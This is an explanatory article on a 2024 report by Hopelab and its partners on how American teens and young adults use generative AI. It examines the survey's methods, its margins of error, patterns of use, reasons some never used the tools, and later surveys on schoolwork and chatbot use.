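# Hopelab's 2024 Survey Findings on How Young People Use Generative AI

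## Who ran the survey, and how precise are its figures?

*Teen and Young Adult Perspectives on Generative AI* is a report on how Americans aged 14 to 22 use generative AI, which produces text, images or sound in response to a prompt. Three organisations published it on 3 June 2024. Hopelab studies young people's mental health and invests in companies that work on it. Pam Omidyar launched Hopelab in 2001, according to ImpactAlpha's *Key to effective investments in youth mental health*. Common Sense Media is an American nonprofit that rates media for families and researches children's use of technology. The Center for Digital Thriving is a research centre at Harvard's Graduate School of Education.

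The findings were published in 2024, but NORC at the University of Chicago, an independent research institution, collected the answers from 4 October to 14 November 2023, about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Generative AI was a side topic in a longer questionnaire on social media and mental health, the third in a series that began in 2018. Common Sense Media (2024) announced the main results on 21 May under the title *A Double-Edged Sword*. That study, by Madden, Calvin and Hasse (2024), describes the methods used for both it and the AI report. Hopelab paid for the survey. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and two individual donors, Jennifer Caldwell and John H.N. Fisher, funded Common Sense Media's work on the AI report.

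Young people helped write the questions. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 39 people aged 14 to 22, some about the questionnaire and some about how to interpret the results. Another 25 people sent written comments on drafts. The questions covered hopes and fears as well as use, and 41% of respondents expected generative AI to have both good and bad effects on their lives over the next ten years.

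Most of the report's material on companionship and advice comes from a second survey. In the same two months, the firm SSRS surveyed 1,545 teens aged 13 to 17, reached through their parents, for a study of pressure and burnout that Common Sense Media released in October 2024 (*New Survey Shows Young People Are Under Pressure*). That survey included one open-ended question about AI. Hopelab and its partners quote the answers but do not tally them, so every percentage in the report comes from the NORC survey.

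### How NORC put the sample together

The national survey has 1,274 respondents: 517 teens aged 14 to 17 and 757 young adults aged 18 to 22. They answered online for $7, which NORC raised to $10 for teens in November. Two respondents chose to answer in Spanish instead of English.

All the respondents belonged to survey panels, which are standing groups of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires from time to time. AmeriSpeak, a panel built by NORC, supplied 958 of them, including all the teens. NORC picks households at random from a national list and invites them to join, so each household has a known chance of selection. Statisticians call this a probability panel, and the known chances justify generalising from the panel to the country. The other 316 respondents, all young adults, came from Dynata, a company that provides opt-in samples, made up of people who sign up for surveys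 themselves.

About four in ten of the young adults are therefore opt-in respondents, whose answers call for some caution. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, found that some people in opt-in surveys answer insincerely to collect rewards, and that false answers are especially common among respondents who give an age under 30 or describe themselves as Hispanic. In *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024), Pew describes an experiment in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 and 24% of those who said they were Hispanic claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true share rounds to zero. NORC hired Dynata to find more young adults from particular racial, ethnic and LGBTQ+ groups, a population similar to those in which Pew found more false answers. Careless "yes" answers distort estimates of rare behaviour the most.

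NORC deleted 44 responses from people who skipped at least half the questions, finished in under a third of the median time, or gave the same answer throughout every grid. It also adjusted the weights of the opt-in respondents to match the population on characteristics associated with the survey answers. These steps remove obviously hasty responses and some of the imbalance, but a patient respondent who invents an identity would pass the checks and could distort the weighting. This doesn't show that the Dynata respondents answered falsely, but the possibility makes the teen figures somewhat easier to trust in this respect than the young adult figures.

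The teen sample has a different weakness because teens need parental permission to take part. NORC recruits them through adults already in its panel. Parents nominate a teenager and consent once, when the teenager joins. For sensitive topics, NORC asks parents again before the study begins, according to its *AmeriSpeak Teen Panel Overview* (2024). This questionnaire included a depression scale, and the published response rates include a separate step for parents, so NORC evidently asked again here. Only 30.4% got through that step.

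The effect is visible in the cumulative response rate, which is the product of the rates at each stage. For young adults, 21.5% of the households that NORC approached joined the panel, 78.9% of those stayed in it, and 25.5% of the panel members invited to this survey completed it. This gives a cumulative rate of 4.3%. For teens, the three rates were 20.7%, 79.1% and 51.8%, and the parents' rate of 30.4% was a fourth factor. Their cumulative rate was 2.6%, but would have been about 8.5% without the parental step. The rate can't be calculated for the Dynata respondents because nobody knows how many people had the chance to sign up.

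These rates look lower than many that other firms publish, partly because NORC counts every stage. NORC's *Response Rate Transparency in Panels* gives the example of a panel survey that could advertise a 60% response rate by quoting only the last stage, when multiplying the rates for all stages gives 1.08%. Still, 2.6% is low even by NORC's method. A 2025 survey of teens by the Associated Press and NORC, whose methodology lists no separate parental step, had a cumulative rate of 10.3% (AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology*).

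Survey researchers disagree about how much a low response rate matters, as Bailey and Brick do in *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* (2024). Brick points to several studies that found little bias in probability samples despite low response rates. Bailey replies, in effect, that a survey which contacts people at random but hears back from very few of them no longer has a random sample. For questions about AI, the worry would be that people who join an online panel, or parents who let their children answer a survey on social media, take up new software more or less readily than other people do. Nothing published with the survey settles whether they do.

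NORC also oversampled some groups, recruiting more people from them than their share of the population would require. The sample contains 346 Black, 375 Latino and 251 LGBTQ+ respondents. A proportionate sample would have included too few of them to draw many conclusions about each group separately.

Weighting then corrects the distortion in the overall figures. Black respondents make up 27% of the sample, while the census benchmark NORC uses for American teens is 13%, so in the totals each Black respondent's answers count for a little under half of one response on average. NORC weighted the sample to match the population by age, gender, race and ethnicity, education (parents' education for teens) and region, and also by LGBTQ+ identity for young adults. It did not weight by household income, which Madden and colleagues say they could not measure consistently because some people in this age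 group live with their parents and others support families of their own.

### What a margin of 5.9 points allows

The published margin of error for the whole sample is 5.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. As Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains, this means that if NORC ran the same survey 100 times, the result should fall within 5.9 points of the true figure about 95 times. In the survey, 51% of respondents had ever used generative AI, so the true share is probably between 45% and 57%.

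The survey's margin of error of 5.9 points is wide for a sample of 1,274 people. In a simple random sample, where everybody has the same chance of selection and everybody answers, the margin for a result near 50% is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n), where n is the number of respondents. For 1,274 people, that is about 2.7 points. The difference reflects the design effect, the factor by which oversampling and weighting raise the variance of an estimate. When some respondents count for much more than others, the estimate is less precise than the number of respondents suggests.

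Madden and colleagues give the margin of error but no design effect, so the figures here are approximations calculated from that margin. Because variance grows with the square of the margin, the design effect is (5.9 ÷ 2.745)², or about 4.6. Dividing the number of respondents by the design effect gives an effective sample size (the term used in Langer Research's online calculator, *MoE Machine*) of about 276. The survey's overall percentages are therefore about as precise as those from a simple random sample of 276 people.

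This is unusual compared with other surveys. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* for a survey of teens in September and October 2023 gives a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. AP-NORC's 2025 teen survey, which also mixed panel members with opt-in respondents, has a margin of 4.2 points. A routine survey of adults by NORC had a published design effect of 1.81. The table shows the results of the same arithmetic for the two surveys that give only a margin.

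| Survey | Respondents | Margin of error (points) | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National survey, ages 14–22, autumn 2023 | 1,274 | 5.9 | about 4.6 | about 276 |
| Pew, ages 13–17, autumn 2023 | 1,453 | 3.2 | about 1.5 | about 940 |
| AP-NORC, ages 13–17, spring 2025 | 1,060 | 4.2 | about 1.9 | about 540 |
| NORC, adults | 1,144 | 3.9 | 1.81 (published) | about 630 |

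Oversampling by race explains little of the design effect of 4.6. If the weights only restored Black, Latino and other respondents to their population shares, using NORC's benchmarks for teens, the design effect would be about 1.15. Most of it must come from other corrections, possibly including one for age. In a typical AmeriSpeak teen survey, 43% of those interviewed are 17, compared with 20% of American teens, so younger respondents have to be given more weight. The extra round of parental consent and the blending of the two kinds of sample may also add to the design effect, but the published account does not break the figure down.

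The survey's margin of error of 5.9 points applies to percentages near 50%, and percentages near zero vary less. For the 4% who used generative AI daily, an effective sample of 276 gives a range of roughly 2% to 6%. Percentages for smaller groups are less precise. If the same design effect holds for them, a figure near 50% has a margin of about 8 points among the 632 users and about 9 points among the 517 teens.

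The margin of error is larger still for comparisons between groups, because each group's figure has its own error. On a question where answers split nearly evenly, two equal halves of the sample would have to differ by about 12 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The threshold for comparing teens with young adults is also about 12 points.

These thresholds are rough because the design effect can be a good deal smaller or larger for another question or group. Hopelab and its partners say they tested differences between groups at the usual 5% level, and they mark many of the significant ones in their tables, but they do not publish the individual tests or standard errors. They report that women and girls were more likely than men and boys to expect mostly negative effects from generative AI (21% versus 14%). If each group made up about half the sample and the design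 effect were 4.6, the gap would have to be about 9 points to be significant. The reported 7-point gap would be significant if the design effect for that question were below about 2.8, which is quite possible, but an outside reader cannot check. Some of the reported differences may also be due to chance, since at the 5% level about one in twenty comparisons between groups that do not differ will appear significant.

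The 5.9-point margin of error is harder to interpret because 316 of the young adults opted in to the survey. Margins of error depend on known chances of selection, which these respondents did not have, so NORC uses a statistical model to compensate. AP-NORC, whose 2025 survey used the same weighting method, acknowledges that statisticians have no agreed way to estimate the variance when a sample includes such respondents. In *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) tells researchers who use non-probability samples to report a measure of precision only with a detailed account of the model behind it. The 5.9 points are best taken as a reasonable estimate of sampling error that does not account for insincere answers or for the people who never replied.

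## How many had used generative AI, and why had the others not?

By the autumn of 2023, 51% of Americans aged 14 to 22 had used generative AI at least once, but few used it often. NORC showed respondents a short description of it, with ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and "Photoshop AI" as examples, then asked how often they used such tools. The table shows the answers for the whole sample and for the three racial and ethnic groups that the Center for Digital Thriving and its partners report separately.

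| Answer | All | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost daily or every day | 4% | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Once or twice per week | 11% | 16% | 14% | 7% |
| Once or twice per month | 12% | 8% | 14% | 10% |
| Once or twice per year | 7% | 7% | 5% | 9% |
| Only once or twice ever | 17% | 10% | 14% | 21% |
| Total who had ever used it | 51% | 48% | 51% | 50% |
| Never | 41% | 37% | 39% | 45% |
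| Did not know what the tools were | 8% | 15% | 10% | 5% |

About 15% of young people used generative AI at least once a week, and 27% at least once a month. Of the 51% who had ever used it, a third (17% of all young people) had tried it only once or twice. This may understate the number of beginners. ChatGPT was less than a year old when NORC began the survey, so someone who had used it twice since its release could choose either "once or twice per year" or "only once or twice in my life". 24% of young people, nearly half of all users, gave one of these two answers.

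When the report came out in June 2024, Axios based its headline, *AI isn't a daily habit yet for teens, young adults*, on the 4% who were daily users. The survey answers were about seven months old by then, and later surveys suggest that daily use had already risen.

### Who used it more often

Black, Latino and white respondents were about equally likely to have tried generative AI, but Black and Latino respondents used it more often. About 22% of Black and 18% of Latino respondents used it at least weekly, compared with 10% of white respondents. Among those who had tried it, nearly half of Black users, about a third of Latino users and a fifth of white users used it at least weekly. White users were the most likely to have stopped after one or two tries (about 42%, compared with 21% of Black users).

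The 12-point gap between Black and white respondents is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, even if the design effect for the whole sample applies. The 8-point gap between Latino and white respondents is statistically significant only if the design effect for this question is somewhat smaller. Careless answers from opt-in respondents, some of whom NORC recruited from these groups, may also have inflated the figures.

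Later surveys make it unlikely that the racial difference is an artefact. *The Dawn of the AI Era* (Madden, Calvin and colleagues, 2024) found that in spring 2024, 18% of Black and 16% of Latino teens used chatbots daily, compared with 8% of white teens. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey with no opt-in respondents, found daily use among 35% of Black, 33% of Hispanic and 22% of white teens. It also found that 55% of Black and 52% of Hispanic teens were online "almost constantly", compared with 27% of white teens. The difference in AI use may therefore be part of a wider difference in time spent online.

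The report is inconsistent on gender. Its first key finding is that ever-use was "similar" across several characteristics, including gender, but its chapter on use says more men and boys than women and girls had ever used generative AI (53% against 48%). The key finding is the safer reading, because even in a simple random sample of this size, split evenly by gender, the gap would have to be about 5.5 points to be significant. The later surveys also found no gender gap in overall use; in Faverio and Sidoti's, 63% of boys and 64% of girls used chatbots. The 2023 difference in weekly use, 14% of men and boys against 8% of women and girls, is somewhat better supported, though that support also depends on the design effect being well below 4.6. Frequency of use did not differ significantly by age or LGBTQ+ identity.

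### Why the never-users had not tried it

NORC asked the 510 never-users why they had not used generative AI and let them choose as many answers as they liked. They chose about 1.7 on average. The answers fall into three broad groups, though the publishers did not group them this way.

| Reason | All | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lack of awareness or access* | | | | |
| Did not know how to use the tools | 23% | 21% | 22% | 23% |
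| Did not know the tools existed | 20% | 35% | 28% | 15% |
| Had no access to them | 10% | 15% | 13% | 8% |
| *Lack of interest* | | | | |
| Did not think they would be helpful | 34% | 17% | 40% | 36% |
| Did not think they would be fun | 13% | 7% | 18% | 12% |
| *Objection* | | | | |
| Linked them with cheating or stealing others' work | 24% | 19% | 16% | 27% |
| Worried about privacy | 22% | 13% | 18% | 26% |
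| Had heard they were inaccurate or biased | 17% | 5% | 19% | 14% |

A further 8% gave some other reason.

The most common single answer, that the tools would not be helpful, showed a lack of interest, but objections or a lack of awareness or access could have been more common overall. People could choose several answers, so the percentages within a group can't simply be added up. Between 34% and 47% of never-users gave at least one answer showing a lack of interest, depending on how many chose both such answers. The possible range is 24% to 63% for objections and 23% to 53% for lack of awareness or access. Only the individual responses would show which was most common.

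The percentages for each reason apply only to the 41% of the sample who had never used generative AI. The 24% of them who mentioned cheating or stealing were therefore about 10% of everyone surveyed, and the 34% who didn't expect AI to help them were about 14%.

Some of the reasons are hard to interpret. The option about cheating also covers "stealing the work of others", so a student worried about plagiarism and an illustrator angry about how companies train image generators would tick the same box. Respondents who ticked it agreed only that generative AI "is associated with" these things, which they could believe without objecting personally. The answer about lack of access is also ambiguous because, as the Center for Digital Thriving and its partners point out, some respondents may have had access without realising it.

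Black never-users differed most from the others. They were more than twice as likely as white never-users to say they had not known the tools existed, half as likely to mention privacy, and about half as likely to think the tools would be unhelpful. These differences are connected, since people who first heard of generative AI from the questionnaire had little reason to hold a view about its privacy or usefulness. But lack of awareness explains only part of the gaps in those two answers. Even if nobody who was unaware of the tools chose any other answer, 20% of the remaining Black never-users and 31% of the remaining white never-users would have mentioned privacy, and 26% and 42%, respectively, would have thought the tools unhelpful.

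The reasons also differed by age. Teens were more likely than young adults to say they had not known about the tools (27% against 16%). Young adults more often mentioned cheating or stealing (29% against 16%), inaccuracy or bias (20% against 12%) and a lack of fun (17% against 9%).

LGBTQ+ never-users seem to have known about generative AI and disliked it. Only 9% had not known it existed, compared with 22% of cisgender and straight never-users. They were much more likely to say that it was inaccurate or biased (34% vs. 14%), that it would not be fun (36% vs. 9%) and that they linked it with cheating or stealing (36% vs. 22%). These differences are large, but the LGBTQ+ sample is small. The published counts of LGBTQ+ respondents range from 154 to 251, so if they were as likely as everyone else to be never-users, only about 60 to 100 LGBTQ+ never-users answered the question.

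### How many had not heard of it

A fifth of the people asked why they had never used generative AI replied that they hadn't known such tools existed. This answer is unexpected because, according to the questionnaire, NORC asked the question only of people who had never used generative AI "but knew what it was". That excluded the 8% who had said they did not know what the tools were.

The likely explanation is that NORC showed respondents a description of generative AI before asking whether they had used it. Those who had never heard of it would have just read a definition and three examples, so they could truthfully answer "never." When asked why, they could also truthfully answer "I didn't know generative AI tools existed." The option of not knowing what the tools were came last in the list, so they would have reached "never," which was accurate, first.

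The 8% therefore understates how many young people were unaware of generative AI before the survey. A fifth of the 41% who were never-users is another 8% of the whole sample, which brings the total to about 16%, or a third of everyone who had not used the tools. This total is approximate because some respondents may have known of ChatGPT without recognising the term "generative AI", and others may have meant that they had found out only recently.

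The same calculation gives about 28% of Black, 21% of Latino and 12% of white respondents. So Black young people were more likely than white young people both to use generative AI every week and to have never heard of it. A single figure for the group, such as the 48% who had ever used it, does not show this split.

### What later surveys found

American surveys since 2023 give much higher figures, but they differ in the ages they cover and in what they count as use.

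| Survey | Ages | What counted as use | Ever used | Used daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National survey, autumn 2023 | 14–22 | Generative AI tools | 51% | 4% |
| Madden and colleagues, spring 2024 | 13–18 | Any of four kinds of tool, including AI search results | 70% | at least 20% |
| The same survey | 13–18 | Chatbots and text generators | 51% | 11% |
| Faverio and Sidoti, autumn 2025 | 13–17 | Chatbots | 64% | 28% |
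| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 9–17 | Any AI, including search summaries | 86% | 24% |
| The same survey | 9–17 | Chatbots | 67% | – |

For the 2024 survey, the polling firm Ipsos questioned 1,045 teens aged 13 to 18 and one parent of each. All the 18-year-olds were still in high school. The sample mixed probability and opt-in sources, according to Ipsos' *Gen AI use for parents and teens* (2024). Ipsos asked separately about search engines with AI-generated results, chatbots, image generators and video generators, naming products for each. The 70% are the teens who had used at least one of the four.

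The surveys behind the 51% and 70% figures asked about different tools, so the rise does not show that a fifth of young people took up generative AI in half a year. Search engines were the most widely used of the four kinds of tool in the 2024 survey, at 56%, and NORC had not mentioned them in 2023. A teenager who had read an AI-written answer on Bing might well have said "never" to NORC and "yes" to Ipsos. For chatbots alone, the 2024 figure was 51%, the same as NORC's figure for all generative AI. Madden and colleagues cite the earlier 51% in a footnote and caution that the questions differed in wording and order.

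Pew's 2025 survey is easier to interpret because it covered only chatbots. From 25 September to 9 October, Ipsos questioned 1,458 teens aged 13 to 17, recruited through parents in a probability panel. The margin of error was 3.3 points. Ipsos first asked the teens how much they had heard about AI chatbots, then asked those who had heard at least a little whether they "ever use" one, with ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.ai as examples. Of all teens, 64% said yes, 31% said no, and 5% had heard nothing about chatbots.

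Pew's wording probably produces a lower figure than NORC's. A teenager who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could reasonably answer "No, I do not" to Pew, but would count as a user in NORC's 2023 survey. NORC's figure falls from 51% to 34% without those who had tried generative AI only once or twice. Continuing use may therefore have grown more by 2025 than comparing 51% with 64% suggests.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) has the broadest definition. The firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 from 18 to 26 March 2026, also through parents in a probability panel, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. The survey asked how often they "use or interact with any type of AI", which included search summaries, learning apps and writing assistants such as Grammarly. Search summaries were the most common, at 75%. Google had begun to show them by default after the 2024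 survey, so a child could now "interact with" AI by looking something up. The 86% partly reflects how many products contain AI, and Common Sense Media warns that it is "not strictly comparable" with the 70% of 2024.

Chatbot use gives a better comparison. In the 2026 survey, 58% of children aged 9 to 12 had used chatbots, as had 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. For all teens aged 13 to 17, that works out at about 73%, compared with 64% in Pew's survey six months earlier and 51% of a slightly older group in 2024. These three figures suggest a steady rise, though some of the last increase may again come from wording, since SSRS asked whether children had "ever used" chatbots.

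The growth in daily use is much clearer, from 4% for all generative AI in 2023 to 11% for chatbots alone in spring 2024 and 28% in autumn 2025. That change is too large to be sampling error. The difference in ages can't explain it either, because teens and young adults reported similar frequencies in 2023. NORC's top category also included people who used the tools "almost daily", which would have raised its figure. The proportion who had ever tried the tools grew more slowly.

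### Who still abstains

Lack of awareness is now a much less common reason for not using generative AI. In Pew's survey, 36% of teens did not use chatbots, but only 5% had heard nothing about them. That is about one non-user in seven, compared with roughly one in three in 2023. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because a teen can have heard "a little" about chatbots without knowing what they are.

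The groups that abstain have changed as well. Now 58% of white teens use chatbots, compared with 69% of Black and 68% of Hispanic teens. In 2023, white people who had never used the tools were the most likely to know about them and the most likely to mention privacy or cheating. Use would therefore be expected to grow most among Black and Latino teens as awareness spread, and the 2025 figures fit that pattern. Income may matter too, since Faverio and Sidoti found that 56% of teens in households earning under $30,000 used chatbots, compared with 66% in households earning $75,000 or more.

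Teenagers have also since raised objections to AI that were not on NORC's list. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a second report on the same Pew survey, found that 26% of teens expected AI to have a negative effect on society. Asked for their main reason, 34% of this group mentioned overreliance or a loss of critical thinking and creativity, 25% job losses, 13% misinformation and 6% the environment. Many of these teens may use chatbots themselves, so their answers are not reasons for avoiding AI. But someone who had never used generative AI and held any of these views about overreliance, jobs or the environment in 2023 could have recorded it only under "other reasons".

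In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 14% of children never used AI. Of these, 36% said they knew nothing about how AI works, compared with 3% of daily users. Only 8% expected AI to have a mostly positive effect on their lives in the next few years, while 20% expected a mostly negative one. Among daily users, 44% expected a mostly positive effect. Low expectations may keep some children from using AI, but those who have never used it have also had less chance to find it useful.

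## What did users do with generative AI?

In 2023, most users used generative AI for information, ideas or help with schoolwork. NORC asked the 632 respondents who had ever used it whether they "currently use generative artificial intelligence (AI) tools, like ChatGPT" for any of seven listed purposes or for "something else". They could choose as many answers as they liked, and chose about 2.4 on average. The last column of the table shows each figure multiplied by 51%, the share of young people who were users.

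| Purpose | Share of users | Share of all young people |
|---|---|---|
| Get information | 53% | about 27% |
| Brainstorm ideas | 51% | about 26% |
| Help with schoolwork | 46% | about 23% |
| Make pictures or images | 31% | about 16% |
| Help in a job | 16% or 17% | 8–9% |
| Make sounds or music | 16% | about 8% |
| Write code | 15% | about 8% |
| Something else | 8% | about 4% |

The Center for Digital Thriving and its partners put the figure for jobs at 16% in their text and 17% in their chart. They name getting information and brainstorming together as the most common uses, and the 2-point gap between them is far too small to rank them. Even the 7-point gap between getting information and schoolwork could be due to chance if the design effect for the whole sample applies to users. The 15-point gap between schoolwork and pictures is large enough to trust.

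The question asked what people "currently" used generative AI for, but a third of users had tried it only once or twice. The list had no answer for people who no longer used it, so they had to skip the question, tick a past use or write something in. The published 53% for "get information" may therefore understate how common this use was among people who kept using the tools. If nobody who had tried them only once or twice ticked it, about 80% of the other users must have.

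The answer options also overlap, because some describe an activity and others a setting. A student who asked ChatGPT for essay topics could tick "brainstorm ideas", "get information" and "help with schoolwork" for a single conversation. The list left out some purposes, including companionship and fun. NORC let people who had never used AI say that they did not think it would be fun, but gave users no matching option. McClain and colleagues report that 74% of teen chatbot users in Pew's autumn 2025 survey had used chatbots for fun or entertainment.

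### How much schoolwork use has grown

The difference between shares of users and shares of all teens matters most in comparisons with later surveys. In Pew's survey, McClain and colleagues found that 54% of all teens had used chatbots for schoolwork and 57% to search for information. Both shares had more than doubled in two years, from about 23% and 27% in 2023. Among users alone, schoolwork rose from 46% to 85% and searching for information from 53% to 89%. Comparing Pew's shares of all teens with the 2023 shares of users would make the rise look small.

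Most of the increase seems to come from a larger proportion of users turning to the tools for schoolwork. That proportion nearly doubled, while the proportion of young people who used the tools at all grew by about a quarter, from 51% to 64%.

Differences in wording account for some of this. Pew asked whether teens had "ever used" chatbots for each purpose, which includes past uses, and required a yes or no each time. NORC asked about current use and offered a single list, where respondents can more easily miss an answer. Both differences would raise Pew's figures. Age probably explains little, because teen and young adult users did not differ significantly in their use of AI for schoolwork in 2023, even though nearly everyone aged 13 to 17, the range Pew surveyed, is at school and many people aged 18 to 22 have left education.

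Pew's earlier surveys measure growth more cleanly because they repeated the same question about ChatGPT. According to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. teens have used ChatGPT for schoolwork*, the share of all teens who had done so doubled from 13% in 2023 to 26% in 2024. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) compares the 26% with 54% in 2025, but the later question covered all chatbots, so it would also count students who used only Microsoft's Copilot.

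Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) gives the most recent figure, reporting that 70% of teens in spring 2026 used AI for schoolwork. It uses an even broader definition of AI, counting any website or app that "simulates human intelligence" to do a task. This includes writing assistants such as Grammarly, and 41% of the teens who used AI for schoolwork used a reading or writing assistant.

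| Survey | Ages | Tools covered | Share of all respondents using them for schoolwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2023 | 13–17 | ChatGPT | 13% |
| National survey, autumn 2023 | 14–22 | Generative AI | about 23% |
| Pew Research Center, autumn 2024 | 13–17 | ChatGPT | 26% |
| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | 13–17 | Chatbots | 54% |
| Common Sense Media, spring 2026 | 13–17 | Any AI tool | 70% |

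### Differences between groups

Black users were more likely than white users to choose every one of the seven purposes, and Latino users fell in between.

| Purpose | Black users | Latino users | White users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get information | 72% | 54% | 41% |
| Brainstorm ideas | 68% | 51% | 42% |
| Help with schoolwork | 62% | 48% | 40% |
| Make pictures or images | 51% | 39% | 24% |
| Make sounds or music | 42% | 27% | 7% |
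| Help in a job | 33% | 24% | 10% |
| Write code | 31% | 18% | 8% |

These percentages come from 158 Black, 190 Latino and 225 white users. All the gaps between Black and white users are statistically significant even with a design effect of 4.6, though the one for schoolwork only barely is. The gaps between Latino and white users are less certain, and the Center for Digital Thriving and its partners found no gap for schoolwork or brainstorming.

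On average, Black users ticked 3.6 of the seven purposes, Latino users 2.6 and white users 1.7. The groups may therefore differ more in how much they used AI than in what they wanted from it. White users were twice as likely as Black users to have tried it only once or twice, and people who had barely tried it would have few current uses to report. If none of those people ticked anything, then among the remaining users, about 78% of Black, 66% of Latino and 69% of white respondents used AI for schoolwork. The gap between Black and white users shrinks from 22 points to 9, and the gap between Latino and white users disappears. Large gaps remain for music (53% of Black and 12% of white users) and code (39% and 14%).

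Careless answers from opt-in respondents may have inflated those two gaps, and the published tables do not separate these respondents from the rest.

Household income could also explain some of the racial differences. Madden and colleagues had no consistent measure of it, so their survey can't be used to compare Black and white users with similar household incomes. Later evidence on income is mixed. Pew found no difference by income in the use of ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024. A year later, McClain and colleagues found that 20% of teens in households earning under $30,000 did all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots' help, compared with 7% in households earning $75,000 or more.

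Pew's surveys show a different racial pattern from NORC's. In 2023, similar shares of Black (13%), Hispanic (11%) and white (11%) teens had used ChatGPT for schoolwork. By 2024, Black and Hispanic teens were more likely to have done so (31% each) than white teens (22%). In 2025, 60% of Black, 62% of Hispanic and 49% of white teens had used chatbots for schoolwork, but this gap mostly reflects higher overall chatbot use among Black and Hispanic teens. Among chatbot users, the shares work out to about 87%, 91% and 84%.

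The groups still differ in how much they rely on the tools. In the 2025 survey, 18% of Black and 16% of Hispanic teens did all or most of their schoolwork with help from chatbots, compared with 6% of white teens. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey of children aged 9 to 17, 55% of Latino and 53% of Black AI users used AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 44% of white users.

Other differences in the 2023 survey were smaller. Men and boys were more likely than women and girls to use AI for information (57% vs. 48%), brainstorming (58% vs. 48%) and code (20% vs. 10%). LGBTQ+ users were less likely than cisgender and straight users to get information (43% vs. 54%) or brainstorm (41% vs. 53%), but more likely to make pictures (40% vs. 29%). Teens made pictures somewhat more often than young adults (35% vs. 28%). The publishers report all of these differences as significant,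 but by the same rough arithmetic, only the difference in coding would still be significant with a design effect of 2. The difference between teens and young adults would be borderline even in a simple random sample. The publishers found no significant differences in use for schoolwork by gender, age or LGBTQ+ identity.

### What "help with schoolwork" can mean

The answer "help with schoolwork" covers both having ChatGPT write an essay and asking it to explain photosynthesis. The separate SSRS survey asked teens what adults should know about how teens use AI, and their answers included uses at both extremes. One said that teens used it "to cheat on everything from writing term papers to figuring out answers". Another used it "to start papers and get a structure to a paper started", then added personal touches. A third described something closer to tutoring: "You can make a special learning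 plan just for you." Some objected to the assumption that students mainly use AI to cheat. The answers were not tallied, and many describe what other teens do, so they show the range of uses but not how common each one is.

Teens interviewed three years later describe a similar mixture. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 15-year-old has chatbots write practice questions, which he answers himself, and a 17-year-old gets feedback on her essays from ChatGPT or Grammarly before she edits them.

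In Pew's 2025 survey, 48% of all teens had used chatbots to research a topic for school, 43% to solve a maths problem and 35% to edit something they had written. Teens' views on using ChatGPT for schoolwork varied by task in the 2024 survey. For researching new topics, 54% thought it acceptable and 9% unacceptable. For essays, 18% approved and 42% disapproved, and for maths problems, 29% approved and 28% disapproved. The task categories don't show whether the teen or the chatbot did the thinking, since "solving a math problem" could mean copying the answer or checking one's own.

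*Teens in the AI Era* comes closer to answering this question. NORC surveyed 1,017 teens aged 13 to 17 from 30 April to 14 May 2026. About a third of them came from an opt-in panel, and the margin of error was 4.3 points. The survey asked the 665 teens who used AI for schoolwork how they used it, and again let them choose several answers.

| How teens used AI for schoolwork | Share of those who did |
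|---|---|
| *Got an answer from AI* | 63% |
| Fixed or improved it using what they knew | 35% |
| Rewrote it to sound like them | 31% |
| Used it as it was | 25% |
| *Got help without a direct answer* | 77% |
| Found ideas or a way to start | 45% |
| Checked an answer after finishing | 43% |
| Got feedback on an answer they had written | 40% |

The two main groups, 63% and 77% of these teens, add up to 140%, so at least 40% did both. The survey doesn't neatly separate students who cheat from those who learn. Of all teens, about 44% got answers from AI and about 18% used one unchanged. Because the question did not cover frequency, a teen who copied one answer all year counts the same as one who copied every night.

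Common Sense Media based its headline for the results, *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), on the 63%. It argues that even students who correct an AI's answer have skipped the work of reaching one. That concern is fair, but the 63% combines students who improved an answer with those who pasted it in. Between 31% and 56% used an answer unchanged or reworded it, depending on how many did both. The other group's use of AI is not clearly harmless either, because finding an idea can be the hardest part of an essay.

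Teens reported mixed effects on their learning. Of those who used AI for schoolwork, 66% agreed that it helped them understand the work and not just finish it faster, but 39% felt they were missing out on learning and 38% said they came up with fewer ideas of their own. When stuck, 65% of all teens first tried to work the problem out themselves or asked another person, while 10% went first to an AI tool and 12% to a search engine with AI summaries.

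A school's rules partly determine whether a use of AI is cheating, but many students do not know them. In the 2026 survey, 33% of teens said their school allowed AI and they understood the rules, 23% said it banned AI, and 9% said it seemed to have no rules. The remaining 35% did not know or understand the rules. Twenty-eight percent also said the rules varied a lot between teachers. Pew's main figure on cheating is therefore hard to interpret. In 2025, 59% of teens said students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often, but they were reporting on other people's behaviour, and each had to decide what counted as cheating.

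## What does the report show about companionship and advice?

The report shows that some teens used AI for companionship and personal advice in late 2023, but it gives no percentage for either. Neither was on the national survey's list of purposes. A respondent who talked to a chatbot for company could have written that under "something else", but the publishers do not say what people wrote there. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a break-up may have ticked "get information".

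The evidence comes from the open-ended question in the separate SSRS survey. SSRS first told the teens that tools such as ChatGPT and Snapchat's My AI, a chatbot in the messaging app, were rapidly becoming part of people's lives. It then asked: "What's one thing adults should know about how teens use artificial intelligence (AI)?"

### What teens wanted adults to know

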